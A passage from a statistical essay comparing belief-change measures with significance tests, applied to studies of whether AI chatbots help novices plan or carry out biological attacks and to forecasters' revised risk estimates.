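where m₀ is the prior mean. This is the same as requiring the study to move the mean by at least √c. It resembles a significance test, but it compares the estimate with what people expected instead of with zero, and the cut-off depends on costs and benefits. The citizenship trial moved the mean by 0.19, so it could qualify. An estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 would be highly significant, with a P value of 0.003, but would leave the mean at 0.3 and would not qualify.

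The rule is different for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to release a model. A result is then worth publishing only if it would change the developer's default decision. It must be bad enough to stop a planned release, or reassuring enough to allow the release of a model that would otherwise be withheld.

In this basic model, as in Frankel and Kamenica's account, a study that narrows beliefs without changing anyone's action has no value. Frankel and Kasy show that publishing such a study can be useful when more evidence will arrive later, because it keeps people from overreacting to a noisy result. Suppose people's beliefs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy study then gives an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1. Their mean moves to 1.5. If a precise null result had already narrowed the standard deviation of their beliefs to 0.2, the same noisy study would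 move the mean to only about 0.1.

However, Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are unbiased only if the decision to publish does not depend on the estimate. For example, suppose the true effect is 1, every study has a standard error of 1, and journals publish only significant results. The average published estimate is then about 2.5. Selecting results because they surprised people causes the same kind of bias.

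Kasy (2021) argues that researchers should state which objective they are pursuing, because making findings useful for policy can conflict with making published estimates reliable. For safety evaluations, the sensible course is to publish all results and use W2 only to help interpret them. Frankel and Kasy propose selective publication rules because space and attention are scarce. In their model, publishing everything would be best if space and attention were unlimited.

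### Two studies of AI and biological attacks

In early 2024, two studies tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Neither found a statistically significant effect, and many readers took both as reassurance.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, compared 12 three-person teams playing would-be attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member, and experts in biology and security scored the feasibility of their plans on a nine-point scale. Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from teams with only the internet, with a P value of 0.64. None of the 12 plans counted as satisfactory.

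Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with. Non-significance alone cannot support that conclusion, but the scores partly support it, because they imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to 0.8 points, which excludes an average improvement of a full point. But the study was small, and differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards and is weaker evidence of what it could have done without them.

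The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants, half biology experts with doctorates and half students. In each group, 25 people used the internet alone and 25 could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The experts with GPT-4 access used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was significant and described the uplift as "at most" mild.

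That verdict depended on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests. Without the correction, ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With a cut-off of 0.005 for each test, the chance is about 5%. The correction also lowers power. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. After correcting for ten tests, the effect must be about one standard deviation for the same power. According to a footnote in the study, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome tested.

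Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake that hid a worrying result. He wrote that researchers need the correction when they search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. If each task were a coin flip, that would happen one time in 32. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's threshold for concern, compared with one of the 25 without it.

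Marcus is right that a single main hypothesis needs no correction, provided the researchers choose it before seeing the data. If they pick total accuracy afterwards because it looks significant, the false-alarm rate rises again. His other arguments are weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. The fourfold difference is based on five people, and an exact test gives a one-sided P value of 0.17.

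Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought neither study was conclusive and noted that the same score differences could have been significant with many more participants. OpenAI itself warned that standard methods aim to prevent false positives, even though missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false positive.

The correction changes the cut-off but not the estimate or its standard error, so the dispute over it matters less for belief change. A reader whose prior for the chatbot's effect in each study was N(0, 1), in points, would give a 16% chance to an improvement of more than one point. RAND's result would move that prior to about N(−0.2, 0.4) and lower the chance to less than 1%. OpenAI did not give a standard error for the experts' 0.88 points, but 0.5 would fit its footnote if the footnote refers to the experts. The posterior would then be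 about N(0.7, 0.45), and the chance would rise from 16% to 25%.

The distances are about 0.6 for RAND and 0.9 for OpenAI. These are rough figures from an invented prior, and the two scales measured different things. Still, the two null results should have moved this reader's beliefs in opposite directions.

Both studies tested models from 2023, and expert opinion changed as models improved. By June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk category for biological weapons, according to Fortune (2025). *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out a serious risk. It calls the decision largely justified, even though existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.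 Later that year, RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users. Anthropic's reasoning works like an equivalence test. Safeguards apply unless the evidence excludes a large effect, so a non-significant result from a small study would not justify removing them.

### What significance tests do better

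Significance tests control how often false alarms occur, regardless of what anyone believes. If evaluators test 100 harmless systems at the 0.05 level, about five will show a significant difference by chance. A regulator who oversees many developers can plan around that false alarm rate.

Rules based on posterior beliefs offer no such guarantee. The two security teams from the first section had priors of N(12, 6) and N(3, 3). If each raised an alarm whenever its posterior gave an uplift above 5 points more than a 50% chance, and the standard error were 3, a harmless system would set off an alarm 14% of the time for the first team and 1% of the time for the second. W2 would be even less suitable as an alarm. The first team, which is more worried, would usually record a large distance for a harmless system because the result would be so much lower than it expected.

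Evaluators can also fix a significance test in advance without agreeing on a prior, as they can with Amazon's rule. But the test guarantees only a limit on false alarms, and the invented trial would miss a real uplift of 5 points 62% of the time. Someone also has to use judgement to choose the outcomes, the cut-off and any correction for multiple tests, and the argument over OpenAI's study was about one of these choices.

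### The problem of vague priors

The N(0, 100) example in the previous section was deliberately extreme, but a vague prior also inflates W2 in the lawn-sign experiments. This table rescores the first and third experiments using three starting priors, all centred on zero. The normalised values are divided by the standard deviation of beliefs just before each experiment.

| Starting prior | W2, first experiment | W2, third experiment | Normalised W2, first | Normalised W2, third |
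|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| N(0, 5) | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| N(0, 20) | 18.5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

(Mikhaeil and Green give 4.0 instead of 4.1 because they round the intermediate values.) The contrast between the non-significant first experiment and the significant third one depends heavily on the middle prior, N(0, 5). Under that prior, about 70% of the first experiment's squared distance comes from the narrowing of beliefs. The prior gives a 5% chance to an effect of more than 10 percentage points in either direction, which is a high chance for so large an effect from a few dozen signs. A sceptic who started from N(0, 1) would have learned about as much from the first experiment as from the third.

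One reply is that researchers can register the prior before the results are known, as they do the rules of a significance test. This prevents anyone from choosing a prior to suit the result, but a team that wanted a high score could still register a vague one. The prior should therefore come from people who gain nothing from a high score, for instance through the expert surveys or prediction markets that Mikhaeil and Green suggest.

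Another reply is to report the distance for a range of reasonable priors. In the table, the third experiment scores between 0.6 and 0.9 under every prior, because the earlier results had already removed most of the starting prior's influence. The first experiment's score varies almost thirtyfold, so any single figure for it mostly reflects the choice of prior.

A range also shows for whom a study was informative. Someone already convinced that the effect of citizenship was close to zero, with a prior of N(0, 0.1), would have moved by only 0.04, compared with 0.27 for someone with the optimistic prior. If researchers publish the estimate and its standard error, readers with other priors can do the same calculation.

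## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices, analysed both ways

The 2024 studies scored written plans and answers, so they could not show whether a chatbot helps a beginner in the laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested that in the summer of 2025. Its trial is also useful for comparing the two standards, because forecasters predicted the outcome before the results were in.

### How the trial worked

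Active Site recruited 153 adults in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday on five tasks that together model the stages of building a virus from a genetic sequence. They began with a warm-up task, handling small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks followed, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring a quantity of RNA.

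Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols. They had to work out what to do and which supplies to ask for, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which at the start included Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers about dangerous biology. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the random assignment, and firewalls then blocked the internet group from using AI tools. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

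Before the work began, the team registered its primary outcome, the share of each group that would succeed at all three core tasks, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, which can detect only a higher success rate with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the team later replaced this test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The team also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because participants did not have enough material to reach the original figure. It made both changes before it learned who was in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour either side.

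### The planned comparison

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at all three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it. These are the results for that outcome and for each task, counting everyone who dropped out as a failure unless they had already succeeded:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
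| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time.

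The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, which is a risk ratio of about 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the observed success rate, the trial would therefore still have produced a null result. Active Site says "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

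The tasks also only partly represent the work of building a virus. The team supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the work, and ran the tasks as separate exercises, so succeeding at all three did not show that someone could build a virus from start to finish. Comparisons on single tasks are weaker still, because participants chose how to divide their time and could not start virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. A difference in virus production may therefore partly reflect a difference in cell culture.

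### Why the trial had so little power

The team had expected far more participants to succeed. Based on pilot work, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and it calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. In the internet group, its estimate was close for cell culture (53% assumed, 55% actual) but much too high for DNA assembly (58.5% assumed, 18% actual) and virus production (42% assumed, 12% actual).

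Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (a rise to about 17%). Both are well below the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues want for studies of harmful uplift.

Low success rates also make the risk ratio less precise. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, give the usual formula for the standard error of its logarithm:

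standard error = √(1/d₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/d₀ − 1/n₀)

where d₁ and d₀ are the numbers of successes with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups. The number of successes matters most here. If 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group had succeeded, as the median forecasts had it, there would have been about 21 and nine successes and the standard error would have been 0.36. With four and five it is 0.65, although the trial had just as many participants.

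The trial paper acknowledges that the low success rates "limit informativeness". Its co-author Luca Righetti, who wrote the METR post, still valued the trial, both because it surprised experts and because it established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

### Signs of modest help

The team then ran further analyses to look for evidence that the primary outcome might have missed. It had registered some of them before learning who was in which group, including one that found the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, on average, over the study period (P = 0.02). The two analyses that readers cite most are exploratory.

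In the first analysis, which was post hoc, the team fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. The model assigns each participant a skill level and pulls each task's estimated AI effect towards the average across tasks. The estimated risk ratio for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model) from 0.69 to 2.35. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The planned comparison has the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence.

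The estimate for the core tasks rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because the model also draws on the tasks where the AI group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with most laboratory work, but less so if AI is good at some tasks and poor at others, as the results for cell culture and DNA assembly hint. The data barely distinguish these possibilities. The team chose the model for how well it predicted results that were not used to fit it, but it scored only slightly better than a version that treats the AI effects on different tasks as unrelated (−309.0 against −310.8, where higher is better). Active Site's public summary gives 0.69 to 2.4 as its best estimate of the uplift. This range depends on the post hoc model, and the interval from the planned comparison is about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale.

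The second exploratory analysis divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For each step except the last one in DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI group reached it. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) In a further model, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is some evidence that AI helped. But anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task tends to persist, and leading at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than leading in 21 of 22 independent comparisons.

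The results for each step also depend on how the trial team coded them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. For DNA assembly, the trial team had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of them had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials. By their last attempt, only 29 were using materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could therefore find more uplift, even if the 2025 result was right for the models of 2025.

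AI help made a much larger difference in computer-based tests than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. The ratio of these success rates is about 3.4, above the upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

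### How far the result moves different readers

Calculating a Wasserstein distance for the primary outcome requires priors, which here are assumptions chosen for illustration. The calculation is easiest with the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, where no effect is 0 and a doubling and a halving are equally far from it, at 0.69 and −0.69. The trial's estimate of 0.79 becomes −0.24. Its confidence interval is 2.40 wide on this scale, and dividing that width by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of 0.61.

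Parry and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters, whose median predictions were a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. The ratio of the two is 2.25 and its logarithm is 0.81. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.7, the prior is N(0.81, 0.7), which gives AI a 95% chance of multiplying the success rate by something between 0.6 and 8.9. The normal rule moves it to N(0.22, 0.46), so

W2 = √[(0.81 − 0.22)² + (0.70 − 0.46)²] = 0.64

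or 0.92 prior standard deviations. The centre of this reader's beliefs falls from a ratio of 2.25 to 1.24, and the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate falls from 57% to 15%.

A sceptic who was already confident that AI would make little difference has a prior of N(0, 0.2). The posterior is N(−0.02, 0.19), and W2 is 0.025, or 0.12 prior standard deviations. The sceptic has learned almost nothing from the same data, with the same P value of 0.759. Of the three other readers in the table, two take their priors from the medians of groups within the survey, and one expected the laboratory to show the same gain as the computer-based tests.

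| Reader | Expected success, with AI and without | Prior | Posterior | W2 | Normalised W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the computer-based gain | 17%, 5% | N(1.22, 0.7) | N(0.39, 0.46) | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| All forecasters | 27%, 12% | N(0.81, 0.7) | N(0.22, 0.46) | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Superforecasters | 16%, 8% | N(0.69, 0.7) | N(0.17, 0.46) | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Virologists | 40%, 30% | N(0.29, 0.7) | N(−0.01, 0.46) | 0.38 | 0.55 |
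| Sceptic | Equal rates | N(0, 0.2) | N(−0.02, 0.19) | 0.025 | 0.12 |

The trial's data were imprecise, with a standard error nearly as large as the forecasters' assumed uncertainty, but the estimate was far enough below their expectations to shift their beliefs substantially. The change in the mean accounts for about 86% of the squared distance for the "all forecasters" prior. If the estimate had matched that prior's mean, the normalised distance would have been only 0.34.

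Someone who accepts the post hoc model learns about as much as someone who relies on the planned comparison, but reaches a different conclusion. If we treat the model's interval for the core tasks, 0.69 to 2.35, as if it summarised the data alone, the forecasters' prior moves to N(0.34, 0.29). This posterior has moved less than the one from the planned comparison but narrowed more, and W2 is 0.63, practically the same as before. The probability that AI helps at all is now 88%, rather than the 68% from the planned comparison.

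### How much depends on the assumptions

The ratio of two median forecasts is a rough guide to the ratio that forecasters expected. Suppose three people predict success rates of 5%, 10% and 30% without AI, and 10%, 40% and 33% with it. The ratio of the medians is 3.3, but their individual ratios are 2, 4 and 1.1, with a median of 2. In the real survey, the ratio of the medians could be higher or lower than the median of the individual ratios.

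The assumed standard deviation of 0.7 matters even more for the raw distance. Halving it to 0.35 lowers W2 from 0.64 to 0.26, and doubling it to 1.4 raises W2 to 1.22. The normalised distance varies much less (0.75 and 0.87 in those two cases), so it is the better figure to quote when nobody has measured how uncertain the forecasters were.

The virologists' row shows a different problem. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it, and these medians were the furthest from the actual success rates. Yet they have the shortest distance of the three survey groups in the table, because their ratio of 1.33 was closest to the trial's estimate. A distance calculated on the ratio leaves out what they learned about how hard the work is for a beginner. That lesson was one of Righetti's two reasons for valuing the trial, and measuring it would require a separate prior and posterior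 for the success rate without AI.

The result also depends on whether we compare success rates by their ratio or their difference. The forecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval for the ratio. They also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which is well outside the interval for the difference, since the trial estimated a loss of 1.4 points with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. We can compare distances using a prior of N(15, 13) for the difference, which gives the same 12% chance that AI does not help as the prior for the ratio. The trial's data move this prior to about N(0, 4), a normalised W2 of 1.3, compared with 0.92 for the ratio.

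Both calculations use the same nine successes. When success is rare in both groups, a trial can exclude a large difference in percentage points but leave the ratio very uncertain. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra people could do the work under the trial's conditions. The ratio may carry over better to other conditions, for instance if people had a year instead of eight weeks and far more of them succeeded without AI.

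Counts of four and five are also small for the normal approximation, which Möller and Ahrenfeldt note generally requires at least five or even ten in each cell of the table. The effect is visible in the standard error, which is 0.61 from the published interval and 0.65 from the formula. Möller and Ahrenfeldt recommend avoiding the approximation by starting with a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) for each group's success rate and deriving the ratio from the two posteriors. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand in both groups, the logarithm of the ratio has a posterior mean of −0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.61, very close to the figures used above.

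The answer changes more with beta priors that represent the forecasters. With means of 27% and 12%, and widths that give the ratio about the same uncertainty as before, W2 is about 0.8 instead of 0.64, because these priors treat the two success rates as unrelated. The forecasters were less certain about the rate with AI, so the low results pull the estimate of that rate down further. A real forecaster who learned that the tasks were harder than expected would probably lower both predictions together. Overall, the forecasters' medians imply a distance of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and the sceptic's distance is close to zero under any method.

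### Cell culture and the 0.05 line

The cell-culture task gave a borderline result. Among all participants, 53 of 77 succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it (P = 0.059). The team had also planned a supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. In that group, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025). A reader who applies the 0.05 cut-off strictly would say that the trial found no effect on cell culture in the first analysis but found one in the second.

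The evidence hardly differs. The second analysis leaves out 25 people, of whom only four had succeeded, two in each group. Removing them raises both success rates and reduces the noise a little. The risk ratio goes from 1.25 to 1.28. Starting from a prior of N(0, 0.5) for its logarithm, the two analyses give:

| Participants | P value | Posterior | W2 | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
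| All 153 | 0.059 | N(0.21, 0.13) | 0.43 | 95% |
| The 128 who attended enough | 0.025 | N(0.23, 0.12) | 0.45 | 98% |

The distances differ by about 5%. W2 does not jump when a result crosses the significance threshold. In the first analysis, one more success in the AI group would similarly have lowered the P value to about 0.04 but raised W2 only from 0.43 to 0.44.

The significant result is fragile in other ways. With a two-sided test, which also allows for AI making performance worse, its P value would be about 0.05. The team did not correct for testing several tasks because it considered each a measure of a distinct skill, but a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would lower the cut-off to 0.0125, and neither analysis would be significant. Leaving people out after random assignment can also introduce bias if those who give up with AI differ from those who give up without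 it. The analysis of all 153 people is therefore safer, even though its P value is above 0.05.

The prior, N(0, 0.5), is also questionable, because it gives a 12% chance to effects that were impossible. Since 55% of the internet group succeeded, AI could not have raised the success rate by a factor of more than 1.8. Nobody who knew the internet group's success rate in advance could have held this prior, and a narrower one would give shorter distances.

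With the same prior of N(0, 0.5), the trial's primary outcome has a W2 of only 0.15, about a third of the distance for cell culture. Enough participants succeeded at cell culture to give a fairly precise estimate, whereas the primary outcome depended on nine people. But keeping cells alive is a routine skill in many kinds of harmless research, so even a precise estimate of how much AI helps with it is only indirect evidence about whether AI helps a novice produce a virus.

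## What forecasters believed before and after the trial

The previous section measured distances between assumed priors and the posteriors calculated from them by Bayes' rule. For this trial we also have forecasters' own answers, because Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute questioned the same people before and after they learned the result.

### What the survey found

The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the trial's results and estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues counted both laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks as human-caused.

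All three groups' median predictions of the success rates were too high. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust because it held in more than 75% of the random samples they drew from their own data. That is fairly weak support, and none of their tests of the differences between groups was significant at the 0.05 level.

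Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. On the risk of an outbreak, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 40% lowered their forecast, although the institute's summary says that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly.

Forecasts of laboratory success fell by a factor of nearly four, while the forecast probability of an outbreak fell by a factor of 1.5. Before the result, the median forecast was that 27% of novices would succeed with the AI models of 2025. Afterwards, it was 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, even though those models would be better, and still only 11% for a repeat in 2030.

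### Why forecasts of an outbreak moved less

An attacker would need more than laboratory skill. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, models the risk with six parameters. These include the number of people with the intent and resources to attack, the chances of technical and operational success, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people it would kill. A trial with novices mainly informs the estimate of technical success.

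The outbreak in the survey could also start without the involvement of novices or AI. Suppose a forecaster attributes 0.2 percentage points of a 0.3% forecast to accidents, governments and trained scientists, and the other 0.1 points to novices with AI. If the trial leads the forecaster to halve the novices' share, the total falls only to 0.25%. Even if the forecaster concluded that novices pose no risk, the forecast would still be 0.2%.

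The answers to another question fit this explanation. Most respondents thought that success in the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus. After the result, respondents changed their forecasts less for questions further removed from laboratory work. They lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to produce a virus from start to finish by notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

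Timing may also have mattered, since the trial tested 2025 models and the outbreak question was about 2028. A forecaster could accept that the 2025 models helped little and still expect later ones to help a lot. But the median forecast of 11% for 2030 suggests that few respondents reasoned this way.

### How much of the change came from the trial

The METR post says that the surprising result caused several people to lower their risk estimates. That is plausible, but the survey cannot prove it, because three months had passed and the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result. No comparison group of forecasters answered twice without learning the result.

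Forgetting earlier answers does not fully explain the changes, because it should have moved forecasts up about as often as down. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur only about 0.6% of the time. Drift towards the middle of the group does not fully explain the changes either, because half of the people started at or below the median and should have drifted up.

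However, they may have moved towards the forecasters who turned out to be right. The 15 respondents with the most accurate predictions about the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% in the first round, lower than the group as a whole. If others followed them, the trial changed beliefs by showing whom to trust, as well as by showing how little AI had helped. We do not know how strong this effect would be. Few participants changed their minds in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks, even though there were cash rewards for persuading others, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

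The fall in the median is also less reliable than it looks. The main text of the institute's post gives a first-round median of 0.3% for all 77 forecasters, but a footnote gives 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% for the 65 who answered twice. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people raised the median by as much as the trial later lowered it.

A future survey could solve most of these problems by telling a randomly chosen half of the respondents the result and asking everyone again on the same day. Both halves would see the same forecasts from other people and live through the same three months of news, so any systematic difference between their answers would be due to the result.

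### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

The middle half of the first-round outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. This range measures how much the forecasters disagreed. It is a poor guide to the width of a prior, because each forecaster might be much more or much less certain than the range suggests. The same is true of the forecasts of a 2026 repeat, where the middle half ran only from 6% to 7.5%. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI is roughly 2% to 13%, so forecasters could agree on 7% as a best guess and still each regard 3% or 12% as quite possible.

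We can combine individual beliefs into a pooled distribution by averaging the probabilities that people give to each value. Suppose one expert's belief about uplift, in percentage points, is N(2, 1) and another's is N(10, 1). The pooled distribution has a mean of 6. Its variance is 17, the average of the experts' own variances (1) plus the variance between their means (16), so its standard deviation is 4.1. If a trial leads both experts to believe N(6, 1), the pooled standard deviation falls to 1, although neither expert has become more certain.

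Each expert in this example moved by a W2 distance of 4 points, while the pooled distribution moved by about 3.2. In general, the pooled distance cannot exceed the root mean square of the individual distances, and it can be far smaller. If the two experts had swapped opinions, each would have moved by 8 points and the pooled distribution would not have changed. A survey report should therefore state whether it gives the pooled distance, which measures how far the community's overall view moved, or the individual distances, which measure how much its members changed their minds.

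Parry and colleagues found substantially less disagreement about the outbreak risk in the second round, which they attribute to forecasters seeing both the trial result and other people's forecasts. The narrower range is evidence of growing consensus, but not that any single forecaster became more confident. People who copy each other can also converge without learning anything about the world.

For a yes-or-no event such as an outbreak, pooling in this way means taking the average probability, which can differ greatly from the median. The published quartiles imply that the average first-round forecast was at least 0.33%, and it could have been much higher. A single respondent who answered 20% would have contributed 0.26 percentage points to the average of 77 people, while barely affecting the median. Using the median limits the influence of careless or extreme answers, but also that of a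 well-informed minority who see a serious danger.

### Whose beliefs to measure

Mikhaeil and Green want the beliefs of the relevant research community, but the survey shows that even a small field contains several. The virologists know the laboratory work best, yet they were the least accurate about what beginners could do in it. The superforecasters were more accurate, but giving their answers extra weight on the outbreak question would assume that people who predicted the performance of 153 novices well can also judge the risk of a rare outbreak.

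These groups may not resemble the people who decide what to do about a model. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared government officials, staff of aid agencies and researchers, mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The officials expected larger benefits from development programmes than the researchers did and were more certain, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. If officials who deal with AI differ from researchers in the same way, the two groups could learn very different amounts from the same study.

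It therefore makes sense to publish a distance for each group and to include the people who will use the result. A later section discusses how much weight to give a dissenting expert, which matters most when planning an evaluation.

### The distance for a yes-or-no event

W2 can be misleading for an event that either happens or does not. Let 1 stand for an outbreak and 0 for no outbreak. If the probability of an outbreak falls from p to q, the cheapest way to turn the old distribution into the new one is to move a share p − q of the probability from 1 to 0. Each bit of it travels a distance of 1, whose square is also 1, and everything else stays where it is. The mean squared distance is therefore p − q, and in either direction

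W2 = √|p − q|

A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% moves 0.001 of the probability, so W2 is √0.001, or 0.032. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no prior is √[p(1 − p)], which is 0.055 here, so the normalised W2 is 0.58, over half a prior standard deviation. The forecasters considered an outbreak very improbable both before and after the trial, and the change is tiny compared with the two-hundredfold range of their opinions, but the normalised W2 makes it look large.

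| Change in probability | W2 | Prior standard deviation | Normalised W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 0.2% (all who answered twice) | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.58 |
| 0.18% to 0.10% (the 15 most accurate) | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.67 |
| 50% to 40% (invented) | 0.316 | 0.500 | 0.63 |
| 0.3% to 1.5% (invented) | 0.110 | 0.055 | 2.00 |

The second row is especially odd because the 15 most accurate forecasters, who were by definition the ones the trial surprised least, have a higher normalised score than the whole sample. Their initial median was lower, so a smaller change produced a higher score.

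The square root also makes learning look greater when surveys are more frequent. If the institute had asked ten times and found a fall of 0.01 percentage points each time, each step would have scored 0.01, for a total of 0.1. That is three times the score for the single fall from 0.3% to 0.2%.

One solution is to treat the level of risk as an uncertain quantity, as in the earlier example with orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the base-10 logarithm of the annual risk has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its centre moves from 0.3% to 0.2% while the standard deviation stays the same. W2 is then 0.18 and the normalised W2 is 0.35. However, this calculation needs a whole distribution over the level of risk, which a survey that asks for a single probability does not provide. When only single probabilities are available, it is clearer to report the two probabilities without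 W2.

### Do people update as they said they would?

Forecasters can also say in advance how a result would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did while the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% did. The respondents evidently thought the trial measured something relevant to the danger.

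An earlier study by the same institute seems to offer a test of such statements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions.

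Most respondents expected that to happen after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 could match a top team. An expert who had given the median answers and stuck to them should then have raised the estimate to about 1.5%. Yet the median was again 0.3% in the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey later that year.

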